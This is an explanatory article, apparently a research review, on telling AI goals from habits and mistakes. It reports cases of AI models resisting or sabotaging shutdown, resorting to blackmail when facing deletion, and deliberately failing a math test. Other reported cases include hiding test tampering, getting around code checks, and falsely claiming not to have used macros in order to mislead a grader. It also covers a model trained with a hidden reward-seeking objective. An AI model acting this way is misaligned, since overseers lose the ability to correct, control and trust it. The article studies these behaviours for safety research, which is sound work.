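The effect of distance supports the same interpretation. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. A network that compared routes should respond to the number of steps. An effect of straight-line distance fits a response triggered by nearby cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several context-dependent goals, but its behavior could also come from a set of learned habits,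 each with its own trigger.

Mini and colleagues could only partly control the network by editing it. They measured the probability the network gave to moves along the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Squares far from the usual path to the corner were harder to reach, so the network still tended to head for the corner. They concluded that the network represents its goals redundantly, in several places.

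Checking only whether the maze network contained a planner would have revealed little about why the mouse missed the cheese. The cheese channels and the distances were more informative because they helped predict when the mouse would go to the corner instead. Planning and unintended goals can evidently occur separately, since researchers found a planner but no harmful goal in the Sokoban network, and an unintended destination but no planner in the maze network.

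Later work on Sokoban networks decoded the networks' plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioral tests with probes in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that was drawn to a useless key. The agent did about as well when the researchers altered a task without making it harder, and it could also handle tasks that required an intermediate goal. But the key's influence suggests that the agent's choices depend on more than the goal it was given.

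A network's preferences are harder to read than its route. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that the numbers an agent assigns to outcomes have no meaning on their own. Doubling them all and adding five leaves the agent's preferences the same. If the engineers find that the robot gives exit B a value of 7, they can't tell whether it prefers B to A until they know its value for A. They could also miss a goal by looking only for such values. Abel and Ho cite a proof that no reward that depends only on the latest state can express certain ways of dividing behavior into acceptable and unacceptable.

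### When should a planner change an investigator's mind?

The effect of finding a planner depends on how much the engineers know about its plans:

| What the engineers find when the robot leaves by B | What becomes more likely | What becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| A planner whose plans they can't read | A goal of reaching B, but also a faulty plan to reach A | A simple habit of turning left |
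| A plan to leave by B, formed before the robot moved | A goal of reaching B, a wrong map or a stored route | Random error along the way |
| A plan to leave by A, which the robot did not follow | Random error or an overriding habit | A goal of reaching B |
| No planner, in a test that usually finds them | A habit or random error | A planned attempt to reach B |

The first discovery should matter least if most robots of this type plan, including those that never fail. It should matter more if planners are rare and the failures look skillful, as when the robot takes a detour to reach B. The last row does not rule out that the robot was pursuing B, because it could do so without planning, by following a beacon.

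A plan to leave by B is much better evidence, but it still has several possible explanations. Blocking the usual corridor can reveal that the robot is following a stored route. The engineers can test for a wrong map by correcting it. Abel and Ho regard the way goals combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior. A robot that was trying to reach A should plan a route to A once it learns which door is which, while a robot that was pursuing B should not.

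Reading the plan also helps with the devaluation test. If the engineers move the charger away from B, they can see whether the plan changes before the robot takes a step.

Finally, they could give the robot an errand. Abel and Ho describe a rat that seeks a big cheese and, on different occasions, one of two small ones. Averaging the two routes would take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would plan a new route to collect all three. If the engineers ask the robot to drop a parcel at the front desk on its way out, a robot pursuing B should plan a single route that passes the desk and ends at B. A robot that only turns left at the first junction would probably end up somewhere else.

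## What have investigations using both kinds of evidence found?

Researchers would learn most about a system by reading its internal plan and also testing its behavior in altered environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a similar approach to GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model that could be distracted by a useless key. The researchers drew grid worlds as text, with one token per square, and asked the model to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid, so the researchers could compute the best moves from any square and count every other move as a mistake.

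The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in the densest mazes were wrong. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model relying on a habit such as heading for one corner, as the mouse in the maze network did.

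In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes there, but 75% of them were steps toward the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes to the goal passed a key, which the model picked up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key there (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%).

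The researchers suspect that the model takes these detours because it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the prompt.

### Wrong moves on a wrong map

A wrong move can be reasonable if the model represents the positions of things incorrectly, as it was for the robot whose floor plan had swapped labels. The researchers therefore trained probes to reconstruct each grid from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. A probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

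*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that a probe with one hidden layer was right 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, while a linear probe was right only 20% to 39% of the time. The paper concludes that the model stores its map in a nonlinear form, but this doesn't follow. A linear probe that receives activations and coordinates side by side can only add up their separate contributions. It cannot learn that different patterns of activations correspond to different goal squares, however the model stores the map.

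The decoded maps are blurry. In the largest grids, the probe marked 87% of the true goal squares as the goal, but only 7% of the squares it marked were correct. When the researchers took only the most probable square, it was the true goal in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, though on average it was less than two steps from the goal.

They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves:

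recovery = (moves that were wrong in the real grid but right on the decoded map) / (all moves that were wrong in the real grid).

Recovery averaged 57.9%, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids. The researchers take this to mean that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

A wrong move can also match the decoded map by luck. On an open floor, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so any given move would be right for about half of all possible goals. Measuring recovery on maps decoded from unrelated grids would help show how much of it is due to luck.

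Overall, the decoded map explains the model's behavior less well than the real grid does. About 87% of moves were correct on the real grid and 82.5% were correct on the decoded map. Combined with the recovery rate, these averages imply that for every 100 moves, the decoded map explains seven or eight of the 13 mistakes but makes about 12 correct moves look like mistakes.

The researchers attribute this to choosing a single position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. But each extra position adds another way for a move to count as correct, so some improvement would appear whatever the model was doing.

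They also tested whether the map affects the model's choices by patching in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at the tokens that the probes read had no effect. The choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or at the last token before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that the model uses the map that the probes found.

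The researchers trained another decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. From the activations before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of the 300 test runs. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but routes contain straight stretches, so a decoder that repeated a likely first move would also beat chance. The accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterward. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the layout of the grid toward the next step.

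The study's internal evidence does not explain the detours toward the key, because the map probes had no label for a key. Researchers could check whether the model already plans a route past the key before it moves, and whether that plan changes when they state in the prompt that the key is worthless.

### Finding a cause by changing the situation

Language models also misbehave in settings closer to everyday work, such as editing documents or running code. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, calls the search for the cause "model incrimination", although the search can also find an innocent explanation. The researchers first read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, looking for possible motives. Then they change the prompt or the environment so that one of these motives no longer applies, and see whether the behavior stops. Since nobody knows the true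 cause, they look for several independent tests that agree. All of this evidence is behavioral, because written reasoning is part of a model's output.

These are their main findings:

| Model | What it did | What the researchers changed | How often it did so, before and after | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Warned investors about a company's client | Removed the ethical problem | 65% → 35% | Ethical concern was the largest of several causes |
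| DeepSeek R1 | Hid tampering with a test | Attributed the tampering to an employee instead of an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% → 7.4% | It wanted to be consistent with its earlier self |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Looked up an answer instead of working it out | Made the honest method reliable | 76.8% → 8.1% | It cheated more when the task was hard |
| DeepSeek R1 | Did badly on a math test on purpose | Clarified what the user wanted | 60.5% → 4.2% | It had misunderstood the user |
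| OpenAI's o3 | Did badly on the same test on purpose | Clarified what the user wanted | 31.6% → 0% | The same, with less confidence |

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was asked to improve a company's email to investors. It found a document showing that the main client used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority, and it often added a warning to the email. The rate of warnings came close to zero only when the researchers removed several motives together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59% by itself, but from 19% to 3% once most of the other motives were gone. Testing one motive at a time would have missed this larger effect.

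Kimi's explanations were only partly reliable. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethics 84% of the time. Yet removing the risk to investors lowered the rate only to 54%, a much smaller effect than removing the ethical problem. The email's recipient also mattered. Kimi warned a company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and a landlord in 11%, so it wasn't simply trying to expose the company.

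DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making a test too easy to keep the model out of weapons, and it sometimes hid this admission. Its reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates whether the note came from the earlier copy or an employee (12.2% and 16.6% across the two versions), which suggests that R1 didn't hide the admission because it trusted its own note more. R1 often argued that it was the same model and should act the same way. When the researchers repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy with newly generated ones, the rate of hiding the admission fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This reasoning therefore contributed to the behavior but probably doesn't explain all of it.

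Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using hints that were often wrong, but it could also find the number in a file. After looking in the file, it called this a legitimate solution about 80% of the time. When the researchers asked about the same conduct in the third person, it never called it legitimate. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a degree of rationalization.

In the math test, according to a document, models scoring above 50% would have abilities removed and would not be released. Deliberate wrong answers therefore looked like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning showed that it often took the document as an instruction to do badly. In those runs, R1 resembled the robot with swapped labels. Singh and colleagues are less sure about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

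*Model Incrimination* extends the same approach to six situations. It reports that reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

### Why did some models resist being shut down?

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, reported one of the best-known cases of apparent self-preservation. Models were solving math problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when instructed to allow it.

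Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers ran 1,000 times in each version:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini allowed the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| The prompt does not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt says to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| The prompt says that this takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
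| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The 7% overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted any other action as a failure, including harmless ones such as submitting the answers early. With the clarified prompts, o3 and o4-mini also did not try to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%.

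Whenever Gemini resisted shutdown after being told to allow it, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions were the main cause of the resistance, and that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

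Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate models' resistance to shutdown, and when Google DeepMind tried those prompts, they worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a task. How often they did so depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction. Models obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt, which is surprising because developers normally put their instructions there.

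One commenter on the Google DeepMind study objected that attributing the behavior to ambiguity misses why it is worrying. The commenter argued that shutdown prevents a system from achieving almost any goal, so a system that reasons well about its goals will tend to resist it unless an instruction outweighs that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that Gemini was reasoning this way about one particular task. He saw no evidence of a general wish to survive and was less worried about goals that come from the prompt, because people can limit those with further instructions.

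Both sides accept that the model was pursuing a goal, which was to finish its math problems, but they disagree about how dangerous that is. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when the prompt threatened to replace it, and should still have resisted after finishing its work. Gemini did neither, although it may not have believed the threat.

### Mistake or misalignment?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the general case for investigating such incidents. It calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. If a confused model deletes the code that monitors it, a filter that holds such commands for human approval may be enough. A model that deleted the code to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter.

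The post lists ten worrying behaviors that turned out to have more innocent causes. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 had made up search results because it took planted defamatory text as an attempt to manipulate it. In another case, models facing deletion often resorted to blackmail, but removing an instruction to consider their ability to keep pursuing their goals reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The examples were chosen to make a point, so they don't show what share of worrying behaviors have innocent causes.

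Researchers also investigated why Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes got around an automatic check on code. The model had to add the check to some code and save a change that passed it. The code already contained many errors, and in 13% of runs the model got around the check instead of fixing them. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If it had sincerely thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have advised someone else to leave them, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model got around the check out of laziness.

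They then tested whether the model was trying to hide what it had done by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review. Kimi did not choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing all the errors. The researchers consider this weak evidence of innocence, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up a shortcut it knew was wrong.

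The laziness could be a goal of avoiding effort or a habit that a long list of errors triggers. A smooth fall in the rate is consistent with both explanations. A test that keeps the list long but makes the errors trivial to fix could distinguish them.

These methods may not work as well on more capable systems. A system with a harmful goal would probably act when it could pass off the harm as a mistake. Investigators also need records complete enough to replay an incident, and they rely on readable reasoning for ideas about what to test. If future models reason less openly, investigators will need another source of ideas, and the model's activations are an obvious one.

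### Do internal tools add anything to the transcript?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to explain a model's behavior. Its system, CHIVE, first looks for unexpected behavior in 30 responses to each prompt. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, and the proposed cause was misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which the investigator can check without knowing the true cause.

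The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. In some versions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

- **Sparse autoencoder.** This breaks activations into features, like those that Lindsey and colleagues used to study the rabbit couplet.
- **Activation oracle.** This is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
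- **Natural language autoencoder.** This describes activations in words.

Predictors did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even when the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better.

The tools sometimes helped. For example, one revealed that Gemma expected a function to produce a random whole number between two limits. In other cases, they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output almost always included both the behavior and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, but these were usually already visible in the transcript. The output almost never showed whether that part of the prompt had caused the behavior.

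This affects how to read system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's recent system cards include, for example, the claim that a model considered it legitimate to get around a restriction on its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought otherwise, and the tools did not help to predict that kind of causal effect. Most of these case studies also lack a comparison with a reader who sees only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as no more than suggestive.

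This test may underestimate the tools because most of the behaviors were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A more sophisticated behavior, such as deceiving a grader, might have a clearer representation in the activations. In system cards, researchers also use the tools to find out what a model believed, which nobody can check by rerunning an edited prompt. Still, there is little reason to trust the tools on such questions if they don't help in cases where researchers can check the results.

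### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one of the tools that CHIVE tested. One language model turns a set of activations h into a short text. Another model sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations, producing ĥ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

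share of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many examples. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and many of the descriptions contain false details. One description for a text about Korean historical records mentioned a source that the text did not. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at neighboring tokens.

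Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, Opus had to do a sum with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It might have misreported the result deliberately or trusted its own calculation. The descriptions mentioned deception at the token where Opus gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that Opus noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. When they traced the features involved, they found that Opus had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and that this outweighed the tool's result.

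The timing matters because a plan to deceive must exist before the deception. But an earlier plan could be missing from the descriptions, since each autoencoder reads only one layer. The traced features are stronger evidence because they suggest an ordinary cause for the wrong report.

In another case, the descriptions made the behavior look worse. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to the code stating that it had not. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the descriptions presented it as a way to mislead a grader. If the descriptions are accurate, the false statement was misalignment rather than a mistake.

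The researchers tested whether such descriptions capture something that affects behavior. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of its activations to describe a penalty instead of a reward, converted the edit into a change in the activations, and applied it at one token. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than random changes did. But Opus's behavior in this experiment was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

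The descriptions also helped to explain a failure that came from faulty training examples rather than an unintended goal. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

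Internal evidence can also help to judge a behavioral test. A model that suspects a test may behave differently in real use, so Singh and colleagues excluded runs in which Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test. But a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in descriptions of 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The researchers consider these rates useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested.

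### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The strongest evidence that internal tools can help comes from a model with a planted objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. The training text included a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

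Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools to investigate this model. To succeed, the auditor had to show that the model knew about the biases it was exploiting. With a natural language autoencoder and the ability to talk to the model, the auditor could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, it got the model to display an odd preference, then found an autoencoder description, often at the token where the model's reply begins, that called the preference a known bias of reward models.

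The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect the model's odd preferences to a single cause. It did not help find many more of them, since they were already visible in the model's answers. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, because it detected individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that linked them.

This fits with the CHIVE result, where the transcript usually contained the information that the tools reported. Training had taught the Haiku model to keep its reason out of its answers, so its activations provided information that its answers left out.

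The audit was easier than a real one in some ways. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer was likely to represent the biases, and an autoencoder at a later layer yielded no mention of reward models. They had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's activations, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. The auditor also did well without an autoencoder when it could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented study.

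The planted objective may also have been easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a more varied set of test cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country. The researchers used several training methods to plant the behaviors and to stop the models from admitting them. Success on all 56 models would be better evidence for a tool than success on one, though these behaviors are planted too.

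A model with a hidden objective, like a planner, can fail for ordinary reasons. To attribute a bad answer to the objective, an investigator would have to show that it affected that answer, for example by weakening the objective's representation in the activations and checking whether the answer improves.

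## How can both kinds of evidence enter one calculation?

Investigators who have a log of failures and a finding from inside the network usually weigh the two by judgment. Bayes' rule can combine them explicitly. If H is an explanation of the failures, x is the internal evidence and y is the behavioral evidence, then

P(H | x, y) ∝ P(H) × P(x, y | H).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An investigator calculates the right-hand side for every explanation, then divides each result by the total. The last term is the probability of getting both findings if the explanation is true. It is hard to estimate directly, but there are three ways to make it manageable.

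Internal evidence can set the prior. The engineers look inside the robot, decide how probable each explanation is, and then update on the log:

P(H | x, y) ∝ P(H | x) × P(y | H).

Internal evidence can also replace the error model, the part of the calculation that specifies how a system with a given goal makes mistakes. If m is something that limits the system, such as the map it uses or the number of steps it can plan ahead, then

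P(y | H, x) = Σ P(m | x) × P(y | H, m),

where the sum runs over the possible limits.

Finally, internal evidence can be a second data set. If z is a hidden state that produces both the activations and the movements, such as the exit the robot is heading for, then

P(x, y | H) = Σ P(z | H) × P(x | z) × P(y | z),

where the sum runs over the possible hidden states.

### Three findings from inside the robot

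Suppose the engineers begin with probabilities of 60% for a noisy policy, 30% for a habit and 10% for a goal. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. Nobody named an exit in advance, so the ten failures favor a habit and a goal equally, each by a factor of 33 over a noisy policy. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors gives weights of 0.6, 9.9 and 3.3, so the habit now has a probability of about 72% and the goal about 24%.

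The engineers then look inside and make one of three findings. Each row is a separate case, not a further step:

| Finding | Probability under noise | Probability under habit | Probability under goal | Resulting probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot plans routes on ordinary runs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 32% |
| A probe reads exit B on failing runs | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| On failing runs, editing the plan's endpoint sends the robot by a new route to the new exit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 81% |

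For the edited endpoint, the weights are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, 9.9 × 0.05 = 0.495 and 3.3 × 0.7 = 2.31. The goal accounts for 2.31 of the 2.835 total.

The probe and planning findings do equally little to distinguish a goal from a habit, since each is only 1.5 times more probable under a goal. The probe finding is much stronger evidence against random error, but this adds little because the log had already reduced the probability of random error to 4%. If the engineers had seen only a single failure, which provides almost no evidence about its cause, the same probe result would have cut that probability from 60% to 10%. The edited endpoint is 14 times more probable under a goal than under a habit, so it raises the probability of a goal much more than either finding does.

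The result also depends on the priors. In this table, random error always starts at 60%:

| Prior for goal and habit | After the log | After also finding planning | After also reading exit B | After also editing the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1%, habit 39% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 26% |
| Goal 10%, habit 30% | 24% | 32% | 33% | 81% |
| Goal 30%, habit 10% | 72% | 79% | 82% | 97% |

After the best of these experiments, an engineer who thinks unintended goals are rare and one who thinks they are common would still be far apart, at 26% and 97%.

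The error rates matter as much. If only 10% of noisy and habitual robots planned routes, finding that a robot plans routes would raise the goal's probability from 24% to 74%. If 90% of them did, the probability would stay at 24%. The edit could also redirect a habitual robot by accident, for example by disturbing the part of the network that controls its turns. If this happened in 35% of such robots instead of 5%, a successful edit would raise the goal's probability to only 40%. With the original rates, a failed edit would lower it from 24% to 9%.

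A larger problem is that the list of explanations is incomplete. The robot with swapped labels on its floor plan would also plan a route to door B, and would also go elsewhere if somebody edited the endpoint. Suppose the engineers move five percentage points of prior probability from random error to this wrong-map explanation, and it predicts the log and the edit as well as the goal explanation does. After the successful edit, the goal explanation has a probability of 58% instead of 81%, and the wrong-map explanation has 29%. Correcting the map would distinguish the two explanations.

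### Internal evidence as the prior

In medicine, researchers have long argued over how to combine trial results with knowledge of how a drug works. In *Evidence of effectiveness*, Stegenga (2022) restates the argument in Bayesian terms. Knowledge of mechanisms affects the prior probability that a treatment works, and the results of a new trial enter through the likelihood. He notes that Bayes' rule doesn't require this division, which is only a convenient way to see what each side assumes.

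Ordinary data hardly move a prior that is close to 0 or 1. Nobody needs a trial to believe that parachutes slow a fall. As an example of a prior near 0, Stegenga cites a trial in which people prayed for randomly chosen patients who had been in the hospital years earlier. Those patients had done slightly better than the others, but the result should convince hardly anyone that prayer helped, because the prayers came after the recoveries.

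The engineers might be in a similar position. If the robot's controller were a table listing one turn for each camera picture, it could not be planning a route to B, whatever the log contained. If the controller were a route-planning program whose destination field contained B, they would hardly need the log.

A trained neural network is rarely this transparent, and incomplete knowledge of a mechanism can mislead. Doctors knew that irregular heartbeats kill many people after a heart attack, so they expected drugs that suppress these heartbeats to save lives. A trial in the 1980s found that patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who did not. Stegenga concludes that when reasoning from mechanisms is unreliable, it should not move the prior close to either extreme. The arguments over whether training favors search are a similar case, because they make conflicting claims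 about what training rewards, and nobody has measured how often training produces a planner.

Internal evidence used as a prior can be collected before the failures or from other copies of the network. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. If the engineers first find that the robot plans, the probability of the goal explanation rises from 10% to 14%, and the log then raises it to 32%, as before. This works only if, under each explanation, the internal finding is unrelated to the particular failures in the log.

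### Internal evidence in the error model

To infer a goal from imperfect behavior, one has to assume something about how mistakes arise. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which a system chooses each action with a probability that rises with its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action).

In the Boltzmann model, a large β means few mistakes. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the model ignores how hard it is to find a good action. They imagine an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange one when the route is easy to find. When the route is the same length but takes more searching to find, the agent goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann model assigns the same probabilities in both cases, so an observer who relied on it could mistake a limited search for a change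 of preference.

They replace random noise with a limit on planning, called an inference budget:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goal, budget),

where the sum runs over the possible budgets. A budget might be the number of steps an agent looks ahead. The sum would be expensive if each budget needed its own calculation. But many planning methods build on their earlier steps, so one run up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

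Jacob and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly. However, the researchers generated the moves with the same kind of planner that their model assumed. They suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from misjudging the values of the exits, and an engineer looking for an unintended goal would want to know those values.

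The gains were much smaller with people. On human chess games, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating, and a competing model that varied how players explore moves predicted 43.77%. The inferred budgets were sensible, since they rose with players' ratings and the time available per move. In a game about describing colors, the budget model did about as well as the Boltzmann model in one comparison and slightly worse in another.

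*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar model for inferring goals from plans that fail. The agent explores a random number of positions, follows a partial plan to a promising one, and plans again. The observer considers many combinations of goal and partial plans and favors those that would have produced the observed moves.

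In one of their puzzles, an agent must use keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. It spends its first key on a door near the blue gem, without realizing that it needs two other keys to reach the gem, and gets stuck. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a planner that looked only a short way ahead would make this mistake.

The researchers compared the method's conclusions with those of eight people who watched ten paths, at least six of which were inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for a method based on Boltzmann noise. This shows that the method reasons more like people do, but not that it is right more often. In the gem puzzles, it ranked the correct goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the path, against 44% for the Boltzmann method. After three quarters of the path, the Boltzmann method led by 80% to 74%,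 but it had an advantage because the researchers gave it the full paths in advance. Both methods also chose from a short list of goals, which nobody has for a language model.

Jacob et al. and Zhi-Xuan et al. inferred the limits on planning from behavior alone. With a neural network, researchers could measure some of these limits directly. For instance, they know how many ticks the Sokoban network computes before a move. The recovery measure for GPT-OSS-20B is a simple attempt to do the same for beliefs. It counts how many of the model's wrong moves would be right on the map decoded from its activations.

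The effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose the robot leaves through the door at the end of its plan 90% of the time, and otherwise through one of the other three doors at random. Usually its floor plan is correct, but in 5% of runs the labels A and B are swapped. It leaves by B. Here is how strongly this one run favors each goal:

| What the engineers know about the floor plan | More probable goal | Likelihood ratio |
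|---|---|---|
| Only that 5% of plans have swapped labels | B | 11 |
| The decoded plan was correct on this run | B | 27 |
| The decoded plan had swapped labels on this run | A | 27 |
| The plan probably had swapped labels, with an 80% chance | A | 3.5 |

With swapped labels, a robot pursuing B would have gone to door A, mistaking it for B. The last row shows what happens if the engineers aren't sure they decoded the map correctly. A blurry map, like the ones researchers decoded from GPT-OSS-20B, should count for less than a clear one.

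An error model can also assume the wrong kind of limit. A shallow search is the wrong explanation for many of Leela's forgotten puzzles, because the network's middle layers had already ranked the winning move first. And if engineers can choose a new map or budget for each failure, they can make almost any behavior look like an attempt to reach A. The sum in the formula guards against this because it weights each limit by the probability that the internal evidence supports, so an explanation that needs a series of unlikely limits scores low.

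### Internal evidence as a second data set

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record both people's behavior and their brain activity. They often fit a model to the behavior first and then look for matching brain activity. *A Bayesian framework for simultaneously modeling neural and behavioral data* (Turner, Forstmann and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which people had to make decisions either quickly or accurately. The researchers estimated each person's caution from their behavior, then found that people whose activity rose more in two brain regions also adjusted their caution more. With this approach, the brain data cannot correct the estimates of caution, because the researchers make those estimates first.

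Turner and colleagues estimate everything at once. For person j, let y be the behavior, x the brain data, θ the numbers that describe the behavior and δ the numbers that describe the brain activity. Then

P(Ω, θ, δ | x, y) ∝ P(Ω) × Π P(θⱼ, δⱼ | Ω) × P(yⱼ | θⱼ) × P(xⱼ | δⱼ).

The symbol Π means the terms for all the people are multiplied together, and Ω describes how θ and δ vary together across the group. If cautious people tend to have a certain pattern of brain activity, a scan will shift the estimate of a person's caution, and their behavior will shift the estimate of their brain activity. The model can also predict the data from a missing scan. *Building bridges between brain and behavior* presents free software that links a model of decisions to brain scans in the same way.

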